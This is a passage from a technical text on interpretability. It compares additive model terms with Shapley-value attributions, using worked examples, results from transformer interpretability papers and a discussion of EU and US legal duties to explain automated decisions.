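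In an additive model, the income term depends only on income, whereas an attention head's output at the last position can depend on every token in the prompt, so changing one word can change every term in the sum. For this reason, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) treats token attribution, which gives one score per input position, as a separate question from component attribution.

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so it can be divided further by position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits each head's direct contribution this way, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up the pieces to compare two parts of a prompt. But after the first layer, the numbers stored at a position already include information from earlier tokens, so a position's share is not quite the share of the token there.

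### Removing a component

Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit and a later component B adds 1, for a total of 4. If an analyst replaces A's output with zero, B receives a different input and adds 2.5 instead. The four coalitions then have values of 0 (neither component), 3 (A alone), 2.5 (B alone) and 4 (both).

| Measure | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fall in the logit when only this component is removed | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
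| Shapley value | 2.25 | 1.75 | 4 |

A adds 3 if it joins first and 1.5 if it joins second, which averages 2.25. B adds 2.5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, which averages 1.75. A alone is worth 3, B alone is worth 2.5, and the pair has an interaction term of −1.5, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

The direct contributions are exactly what each component adds when the components join in the order the network computes them. Everything upstream of a component is then already present when it joins, as in a normal run. Direct logit attribution is therefore a fixed-order rule, like the one that violated the symmetry axiom earlier. It assigns the whole interaction of −1.5 to B, the later component. The Shapley value also averages over orders in which B runs without A, which never happens in normal use.

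As with features, the result depends on what replaces an absent component. Common choices are zeros, the component's average output, and its output on another prompt. Suppose B always writes 2.5 minus half of what A writes, and A writes 2 on average. If we replace A's output with its average, B writes 1.5 and the logit falls by 0.5, compared with 1.5 when we replace A's output with zero.

### Compensation in trained models

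Researchers first saw this pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three "name mover" heads contribute directly to the correct answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

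McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in a model with 7 billion parameters that was completing factual statements. They expected that removing a layer would reduce the output by at least the layer's direct contribution, since removal could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the reduction was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the direct contribution of attention layer 20. They named this compensation the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout does not explain the compensation.

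Some of the compensation comes from components that normally lower the answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the compensation in the GPT-2 Small task to two heads that lower the score of names the model is already predicting. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the answer's score less.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured compensation, which they call self-repair, on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads of several models, but it varied widely from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

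Part of the effect came from the scale $\sigma$. If removing a head changes the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, and nothing else downstream changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it shrinks $\sigma$ so that $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the 0.5 drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the scale can offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they call this a rough indication. An analyst can remove this source of disagreement by holding the scale fixed in both breakdowns.

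### Switches or standing counterweights?

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the opposition is there all along and that removal only releases it. Halving A's output can separate these two accounts, but removing A completely can't, because it shows B's output at only one other level of A. If B always subtracts half of what A writes, halving A's output will make B write 1.75, halfway between 1 and 2.5. If B switches on only when A fails, it may still write 1.

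Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a linear response with a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the responses at levels in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

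This is good evidence for the gradual account within the naturally occurring range of values, but not beyond it, where the responses levelled off. The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units, because the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This needn't contradict the earlier 30%, which was for removing whole attention heads.

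Components can also oppose each other when none has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. The next layer may therefore cancel part of a large direct contribution, much as the terms for households and population cancelled in the housing models.

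Other components may do nothing unless something upstream is missing. Suppose A writes 3, and B writes 0 when A is present and 2 when A is absent. B's direct contribution is 0 and removing it alone changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant by both measures. Its Shapley value is 1, the average of what it adds without A (2) and with A (0). Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activity, derivative and individual removal in the intact model can reliably distinguish such a backup from a component that never does anything.

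Their own method removes a chosen set of components and measures how much the effect of removing each remaining one grows. On the GPT-2 Small task, it separated the eight known backup heads from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The growth in a component's effect is the sum of all its interaction terms with the removed set, so the method isolates interactions that a Shapley value would mix with the component's ordinary effect. It needs only two extra evaluations per candidate. Exact Shapley values for the model's 144 heads would need $2^{144}$ coalitions, and even one sampled order takes 144 evaluations. However, the analyst has to know which components to remove first.

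### Exact sums over input tokens

Someone who wants to know which words mattered needs a sum over tokens. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtains one from existing models without retraining them. Most of the nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a linear quantity by a factor that also depends on the input. For example, attention multiplies the copied information by attention weights, and normalisation multiplies by $1/\sigma$. Golden runs the model once, records these factors and treats them as constants. In models without added constants (biases), everything that remains is linear, so the output vector is

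$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $J_i$ is a matrix that depends on the whole prompt. Multiplying each $J_i x_i$ by the weights for a particular next token then gives one number per input token. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the sum reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision, and one in a thousand at half precision.

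Golden notes that the match holds at the prompt itself but not for nearby inputs. The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why. At $x = 3$, we can write the output of 9 as a weight of 3 times an input of 3. If $x$ rises to 3.1, keeping the weight at 3 gives an increase of 0.3, but the output rises by 0.61 because the weight rises too. The ordinary derivative, 6, gets the increase about right but, like LIME's slopes, gives the wrong total, since 6 times 3 is 18. In a nonlinear model, one number generally can't give both the total and the effect of a small change.

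Freezing also means choosing which feature gets the credit. The product $x_1x_2$ equals 6 at (2,3), and freezing either feature as a weight gives the other all 6. With a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 3 each, and setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 6. Golden's method freezes the attention weights, so a token gets credit for the information that heads copy from it, but not for directing a head's attention to another token.

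### Networks built to be read as W(x)x

Another approach is to change the network so that its sum is easier to interpret. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, convert existing language models into B-cos networks, a design from computer vision. An ordinary linear unit computes $w \cdot x + b$. A B-cos unit computes

$$\hat w \cdot x \;\times\; |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is 1.5. The second factor shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. With a cosine of 0.81 the unit keeps 90% of its output, and with 0.25 it keeps half. Training therefore favours weights that line up with patterns useful for the task, which makes the resulting explanations less noisy.

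Because the network has no biases, its output for an input $x$ is the matrix product $W(x)x$, and each token's contribution is its part of that product. The converted version of BERT, an older model often used to classify text, lost about 1% accuracy or less on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2% on film reviews. The matrix $W(x)$ still changes with the input, so these contributions have the same limitation as Golden's.

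### What masking a token means

An analyst can apply Shapley values to text by treating the tokens as players and masking the absent ones. The output to divide might be a classifier's score for one class or a language model's logit for one next token. Permutation sampling takes about 500 model runs per sampled order for a 500-token text, so grouping tokens into words or sentences can save a lot of computation.

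To mask a token, the analyst can delete it, replace it with a special mask marker, set its embedding to zero, or fill the gap with likely words from another model. Deletion moves the remaining words together and can produce a fluent text with a different meaning. A mask marker keeps the other tokens in their positions, but only some models, such as BERT, were trained with one. Filling the gap with likely words comes closest to the conditional value function.

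The sign of a word's Shapley value can depend on whether missing words are deleted or replaced with a marker. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not good" a score of −2, "not" alone −0.5, and an empty text 0. With deletion, "good" alone scores 2. Adding "good" then raises the score by 2 in an empty text and lowers it by 1.5 after "not", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. With a marker in place of "not", "good" might score only 1, because the marker could be hiding a negation. If the other scores stay the same, the Shapley value of "good" becomes −0.25.

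| Method | Value of "good" alone | Share of "not" | Share of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | −2.25 | 0.25 |
| Mask marker | 1 | −1.75 | −0.25 |

Both rows add up to −2, and both are exact. More sampling would not settle whether "good" pushed the score up or down.

Wang and colleagues compared the B-cos contributions with sampled Shapley values in two tests where higher scores are better. The masking test hides the tokens with the largest contributions and measures the average fall in the predicted class's probability. The pointing test joins texts from different classes, without masking any tokens, and measures how much of the positive credit for each class falls on the matching text. A score of 50 on the pointing test is no better than chance.

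| Explanation | News: masking / pointing | Film reviews: masking / pointing | Hate speech: masking / pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values, ordinary BERT | 44.0 / 82.9 | 58.3 / 71.3 | 44.9 / 67.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values, B-cos BERT | 15.9 / 52.7 | 36.0 / 52.1 | 39.6 / 65.0 |
| B-cos contributions, B-cos BERT | 64.2 / 87.9 | 75.3 / 70.3 | 59.7 / 77.6 |

The paper concludes that the B-cos contributions are consistently more faithful. That holds within the B-cos model, but in the pointing test on film reviews, Shapley values for ordinary BERT did slightly better. The tests don't show why the sampled values did so poorly on the B-cos model. Sampling error, the model's response to masked text and the difference in definition could all have contributed.

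### Training a network to output its own Shapley values

In the networks described so far, the additive terms and the Shapley values are separate quantities. Two recent methods train a network so that its terms equal or nearly equal its Shapley values.

Enouen and Liu call their method InstaSHAP. It trains an additive model with interaction terms of up to $k$ features, but hides random sets of features during training. Let $v_x(S)$ be the target value when only the features in $S$ are present, shifted so that it is 0 when none are. The training minimizes

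$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(v_x(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} \phi_T(x_T)\Big)^2\Big],$$

with $S$ drawn according to Kernel SHAP's weights. A term counts only if all its features are present. Ordinary training always includes every term, so it can't distinguish between different ways of writing the same function.

In the running example, $2x_1 + x_1x_2$, two versions of the model both predict 3 at (1,1). One has terms of 2, 0 and 1 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and the pair, and the other has 3, 0 and 0. When $x_2$ is hidden using a zero baseline, the target for $x_1$ alone is 2, so the second version is off by 1 and training moves the model away from it. The equal-split formula then gives Shapley values of 2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Enouen and Liu use the conditional function instead of a baseline, so their terms also include redundant interactions.

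On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated the Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP, which trains an unrestricted second network to output them. But the restriction to small interactions hurts performance on harder tasks. Enouen and Liu trained image classifiers to recognize 200 bird species, and limited the additive ones to terms that each cover a small block of image patches.

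| Model | Species correct | Family correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Terms of 3 × 3 patches | 46.8% | 66.8% |
| Terms of 2 × 2 patches | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Terms of single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |

The additive models' terms would be easy to read, but these models are much weaker classifiers than the unrestricted network. Enouen and Liu take this gap as evidence that one Shapley value per patch oversimplifies what the unrestricted network does.

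ViaSHAP, from Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, drops the restriction. The network outputs one number $\phi_i(x)$ per feature, each of which may depend on all the features, and its prediction is their sum, $F(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x)$, with an optional link function. Any function can be written this way, so the sum alone guarantees nothing about the shares. Training therefore adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

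$$\text{prediction error} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(F(x_S) - F(0) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $F(x_S)$ is the same network's prediction with the absent features set to a baseline of 0, which is their mean after standardization.

Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that minimizes the penalty outputs exact Shapley values, but their proof assumes that the minimum is zero, which is possible only for an additive model. In the running example at (1,1), the exact shares of 2.5 and 0.5 each differ by 0.5 from the value of the single feature, so the penalty is 0.25. The additive function $2.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ has zero penalty, but it predicts 2.5 at (1,0), where the correct value is 2. The penalty therefore moves the shares towards the Shapley values and the model towards additivity. This may partly explain why larger values of $\beta$ gave more accurate shares in the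 paper's tests. Predictions became less accurate only when $\beta$ was extremely large.

The researchers tested ViaSHAP on 25 datasets and compared its shares with those from Kernel SHAP, which they ran on the same network until its estimates converged. The table shows five of the datasets for one version of the network. AUC measures predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The last three columns give the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares, where 1 means identical proportions. The last column also comes from networks without a link function.

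| Dataset | AUC, ViaSHAP | AUC, XGBoost | Similarity, default | Similarity, no link function | Similarity, background of 128 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.448 |
| Elevators | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.497 |
| House 16H | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.926 |
| Indian Pines | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.796 | 0.683 | 0.021 |
| MC1 | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.466 | 0.951 | 0.568 |

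Over all 25 datasets, this version had the best average rank for accuracy, although its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. It also predicted better than an identical network trained without the penalty. Without a link function, the similarity was above 0.94 on 21 of the datasets. The order of the features was less reliable. On the Bank32nh dataset, the similarity was 0.948 but the rank correlation was only 0.648.

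These results are for a single baseline. To make the network's shares interventional, the researchers trained it with a background of 128 rows. Its predictions got worse on 13 of 14 datasets, and the shares often bore little relation to the converged values. An analyst who wants interventional shares would still have to run a separate explainer on the trained network.

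## Tracing a difference to its cause and choosing what to report

When a list of model terms disagrees with a SHAP chart of the same prediction, an analyst can usually find the reason by removing the possible causes one at a time. The order matters because, for example, comparing standard errors is pointless while one breakdown is in log-odds and the other in probabilities.

1. Make sure that both breakdowns divide the same output among the same features. The base value plus the shares should equal the score that the model terms and the intercept add up to.
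2. Centre every model term, including the interaction terms, on the background that the Shapley program used. If it used a single baseline, subtract each term's value at the baseline instead.
3. Find out which value function the program used. If it was conditional or path-dependent, recompute the shares with the interventional one.
4. Divide each interaction term among its features. The safest way is to calculate the Shapley values of that term alone with the same background, which takes four averages for a pair.
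5. Compare whatever difference remains with the standard error of the shares.

Differences in feature grouping are easy to overlook. A model may have one term for location where the SHAP chart has separate bars for latitude and longitude. Adding the two bars gives the right total for location if it doesn't interact with other features, but otherwise it may not. Suppose the term $x_1x_2x_3$ equals 1 against a zero baseline, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two coordinates. If the three features are separate players, each gets 1/3, so the total for location is 2/3. If location is a single player, location gets 1/2.

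Each cause leaves its own pattern, which is easier to see across many rows than in a single prediction.

| Pattern | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The base value plus the shares equals a probability, but the terms add up to log-odds | Different output scales | Explain the model's score instead |
| Each feature's share differs from its term by a constant that is the same in every row | Different zero points, or a small background sample | Centre on the same rows, then draw a new background |
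| A feature that the model never reads gets credit | Conditional value function | Recompute with the interventional function |
| Rows with the same feature value have different shares, and new seeds reproduce the scatter | Interaction terms, a different value function or a link function | See whether the feature appears in any interaction term |
| Shares change between runs with the same background | Too few sampled coalitions | Increase the budget |

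If a feature appears in no interaction term, scatter in its shares points to the value function, the output scale or sampling.

Sarpong and Commey propose a similar procedure for comparing any two attribution methods. The analyst matches the output and the feature grouping, compares value functions and baselines, and measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget before concluding that the methods disagree. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Since many attribution methods compute different quantities, low agreement alone doesn't show that any of them is faulty. A comparison with model terms also requires a step for dividing interaction terms, which their procedure lacks.

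### A full account of the example at (1,1)

Suppose the documentation for $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ lists terms of 2 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for the pair, while a SHAP chart for the input (1,1) shows 1.05 and 0.45. The program drew ten background rows from a population in which all four combinations are equally likely. The sample contained three rows each of (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and one of (0,1), so the sample means are 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$.

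| Stage | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model terms as listed | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Pair term split, baseline (0,0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | – | 3 |
| Uniform background | 1.375 | 0.375 | – | 1.75 |
| Ten sampled rows | 1.05 | 0.45 | – | 1.5 |

The share of $x_1$ is 0.95 below its listed term. Splitting the pair term adds 0.5, moving from the zero baseline to the uniform background subtracts 1.125, and using the sampled rows subtracts another 0.325. For $x_2$, the same three changes contribute +0.5, −0.125 and +0.075. The interventional and conditional functions give the same result with the uniform background because its features are independent.

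The table splits the pair term before changing the reference because every listed term is already 0 at (0,0). The numbered steps reverse this order. Centring the terms on the uniform background first gives 1, 0 and 0.75, and splitting the pair term then gives 1.375 and 0.375, as before. However, the split now accounts for only 0.375 of the change in $x_1$'s attribution. An account should state the order of its steps because the size of each cause depends on it.

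Halving the centred pair term worked here because the two features have the same mean. Their means differ in the ten-row sample, so halving would give 1.15 and 0.35 instead of 1.05 and 0.45. The correct split uses the average of the product for each coalition: 0.3 with neither feature present, 0.4 with $x_1$, 0.6 with $x_2$ and 1 with both. Feature $x_1$ adds 0.1 or 0.4, depending on the order, so it gets the average, 0.25, from the pair term. Feature $x_2$ adds 0.3 or 0.6 and gets 0.45.

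The last step is to compare the remaining differences, −0.325 and +0.075, with their standard errors. Treating each of the ten rows as a baseline gives ten pairs of shares, and their spread implies standard errors of about 0.43 and 0.14. Both differences are smaller than one standard error, so sampling is enough to explain them. Ten rows are also too few to establish which feature has the larger share, because the difference of 0.6 between the two shares has a standard error of about 0.48.

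### Testing whether a black box is nearly additive

A black-box model has no list of terms to compare with its SHAP values. People often read the SHAP values as if they were terms, which is reasonable only if the model is nearly additive.

An analyst can use Enouen and Liu's test to check whether an additive model matches the black box's accuracy or its predictions. On the bird images, an additive model with single-patch terms was more than 30 percentage points less accurate at identifying species than the unrestricted network. Enouen and Liu say an analyst can respond to such a gap either by building a better additive model, perhaps with interaction terms, or by accepting that SHAP is not a sufficient explanation. A failed test is not conclusive, since someone might train a better additive model, but a gap that large is a strong warning that SHAP may not be sufficient.

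Comparing the additive copy's predictions with the black box's is a better test of the copy than comparing their accuracy. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of cases. If the shares are interventional, the copy should also match the black box on rows that mix values from the input and the background, because the value function evaluates the model on those rows. If the shares are conditional and the features are correlated, even a perfect copy's additive terms can differ from the shares.

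The local test from Günther and colleagues uses the shares themselves. Its bound on the additive copy's mean squared error is $n^2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ limits the variance left in each share once that feature's value is known. The running example shows how the bound works. With the uniform background and all four inputs as the region, the results are:

| Input | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Prediction | Additive copy |
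|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.375 | 0.375 | 3 | 2.75 |
| (1,0) | 1.125 | −0.375 | 2 | 2.25 |
| (0,1) | −1.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0,0) | −1.125 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |

When $x_1 = 1$, its share is either 1.375 or 1.125, both 0.125 away from the average of 1.25. Every other share is also 0.125 from the average for its feature value, so $\varepsilon = 0.125^2 \approx 0.0156$ and the bound is $4\varepsilon = 0.0625$. The additive copy, which uses the average shares, is off by 0.25 everywhere, so its mean squared error is exactly 0.0625.

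The error reaches the bound here because the two shares deviate in the same direction in every row. With more features, the bound is often too high. For 20 features whose shares each have a standard deviation of 0.05 around their curves, the bound allows a typical error of 1, but the error would be only about 0.22 if the deviations were unrelated. Fitting the additive copy and measuring its error directly is therefore better. Günther and colleagues also suggest this as a way to choose the region.

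They also prove a converse. If some additive model stays within $\delta$ of $f$ on all inputs, including mixed ones, the unexplained variance of each share is at most $4\delta^2$. This is because replacing $f$ with the additive model changes every coalition's value by at most $\delta$, and so changes each share by at most $2\delta$. Therefore, if the shares are widely scattered, no additive model is close to $f$ everywhere.

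### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also say which conclusions it supports. They call the result an explanation card and give an example for a doctor checking a prediction of heart disease.

The card starts with the prediction and a region defined by the 50 most similar patients. For each feature, it plots these patients' SHAP values and a curve fitted to them. Two dotted lines show how the prediction responds to the feature. To draw them, the provider varies the feature for each patient while keeping the others fixed, shifts the resulting curve to pass through that patient's point on the plot, and takes the highest and lowest values over all the patients. When the dotted lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge roughly how the prediction would change if the feature did, but the plot is little help for this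 when they are far apart.

The card addresses three mistakes. In one random forest, patients of almost the same age had SHAP values for age of opposite sign, so it would be a mistake for a doctor who sees a value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old's age to assume that similar patients have similar values. The other two mistakes are reading a rising plot as proof that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, or that predicted risk generally rises with age.

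A "local" region can still be large. The region in the example covers ages 29 to 62 and cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, so a doctor shouldn't assume that all 50 patients closely resemble the patient in question.

The paper has a simpler card for a rejected loan applicant. It is based on a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would reverse the decision. The card advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It also says that larger savings would work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the outcome. The researchers could state these limits exactly because the model was a single decision tree, whose splits define the region where the advice holds. Finding such a region is harder for more complex models.

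Providers could generate cards automatically from text templates. Günther and colleagues have not tested whether readers make the three mistakes or whether cards prevent them, and they leave both questions to future user studies.

### An additive model, or SHAP on a more accurate one?

An additive model has the advantage that the terms it reports are the ones it adds up to make the prediction. Obtaining them doesn't require choosing a background, and interactions are listed separately. On tabular data, using an additive model may lose little or no accuracy. In Enouen and Liu's bicycle-hire and tree-species experiments, an additive model with some interaction terms slightly outperformed a neural network. They conclude that training an interpretable model is better than explaining a black box, especially when the accuracy is the same. Two datasets are limited evidence, though, and boosted trees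 often outperform plain neural networks on tabular data.

The case for SHAP is strongest when an additive model would make many more mistakes. On the bird images, even terms covering blocks of nine patches left a gap of about 18 percentage points, and few people would accept that loss for a clearer explanation. SHAP also works on existing models that an organisation cannot replace, including those bought from a supplier.

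A large accuracy gap between the black box and the additive model is the best reason to use the black box, but it also suggests that the black box relies on interactions that one number per feature can't describe. An analyst who finds such a gap should therefore report interactions separately or run the local test, since a model can be far from additive overall but nearly additive around a particular case.

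Evidence from users gives little reason to expect SHAP to improve decisions. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. With an explanation, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without one, depending on the value function, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

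Confidence rose more clearly. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation when people saw conditional values, and 1.49 times when they saw values computed with a baseline of feature means. The researchers warn of automation bias, where people trust a system more without making better decisions. Technical scores also didn't match what people found clear. The all-zero baseline did best on the feature-removal test but got the worst clarity ratings, while a version that fills in each absent feature independently of the others got the best.

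Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, so the results may not apply to experts. The study also can't show whether people understand model terms better than SHAP values. Some of its models were logistic regressions, but participants saw Shapley values for those too, and the main results combine both kinds of model. Readers could misinterpret model terms in other ways, such as by ignoring the zero point, overlooking a pair term or treating one of two correlated features as the sole cause.

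### Debugging, auditing and giving reasons

A developer debugging a model wants to know what it does with its inputs. The model's own terms are best for this, followed by interventional Shapley values on the scale on which the model adds those terms. Interaction terms should stay separate, because a fault may lie in one pair of features, and splitting the term would spread the fault over the bars for both features.

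An auditor has to consider who supplied the numbers, because the supplier can choose background data that hides a sensitive feature's share. The auditor should draw the background data independently or ask for the model. To find out whether other features act as a proxy for the sensitive one, the auditor must separately compare outcomes between groups, though conditional shares can suggest which features to check.

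An applicant who is refused usually wants to know what set them apart from those who were accepted. Suppose an additive credit score gives an applicant −0.4 for income and −0.6 for debt, while accepted applicants average +0.3 for income and −0.5 for debt. Debt has the more negative term, but the applicant is 0.7 below the accepted average on income and only 0.1 below it on debt, so centring the terms on accepted applicants makes income the main reason for the refusal.

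The applicant still can't tell from this reason how much more income would be enough. To find out, the lender has to change the income, recompute the decision and check that nearby values give the same result. The lender should list features as tied when their shares are within sampling error of each other, because an arbitrary order could lead the applicant to focus on the wrong one.

### Legal duties to explain

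The European Union's AI Act has two main provisions on explaining high-risk systems, which Günther and colleagues analyse. Article 13 requires the provider, which develops the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives individuals a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

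An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed Article 13 and most other high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the Annex III uses.

Article 86 is not in the postponed sections. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment leaves dates it doesn't mention unchanged. On that reading, Article 86 already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes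 significantly. It is therefore doubtful that a rejected borrower can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

People also have rights under EU data-protection law. Günther and colleagues cite a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice and conclude that people are owed some form of explanation for decisions made entirely by machines. None of these rules requires Shapley values or any other specific method. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help providers and deployers meet their duties under the Act, but the technical standards that will guide compliance are still being prepared.

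In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and governs how lenders communicate adverse actions such as refusals, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special-purpose credit programs, and eliminates the "effects test" for disparate impact, under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a group.

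None of the three changes concerns adverse-action notices, so lenders should not treat the new rule as permission to stop explaining refusals. But the first change weakens one legal reason to audit credit models for proxies. The CFPB also withdrew a number of guidance documents in 2025, so lenders that rely on older guidance about automated decisions should check that it is still in force.

### What a report must state

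Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Seven items describe the calculation: the model and output, the features, the reference, the value function, the sampling design, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error. The other three cover the evidence: a sanity check (such as confirming that randomising the model's weights changes the explanation), a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

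The example report for a credit-risk model with 14 features takes only a short paragraph. It gives exact TreeSHAP values with no sampling error, but the background is a sample of 1,000 training rows. Unless those rows are the intended reference, the choice of rows still adds error to the shares, and the report should give the size of that error.

The checklist is for attribution methods, so a report that also includes model terms needs a few more details. It should state:

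- the output and its scale, and how the features are grouped
- the zero point of the model terms, and whether the interaction terms are as listed or purified, and for which distribution
- the software version and seed used to train the model
- the value function, the background rows and who chose them
- the estimator, its budget and the standard error of each share
- the prediction, the intercept and the base value, so that readers can check both totals
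- which features are tied, and what the numbers can't show, such as the effect of changing a feature

A report on the running example could be short. The model's score at (1,1) is 3, of which 2 comes from $x_1$ and 1 from the pair, with every term measured from zero. Against ten randomly drawn background rows with an average score of 1.5, the interventional shares are 1.05 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.14. These errors come only from the choice of rows, because the calculation covered all four coalitions. They are too large to rank the two shares. Setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the score by 3, and setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower it by 1.
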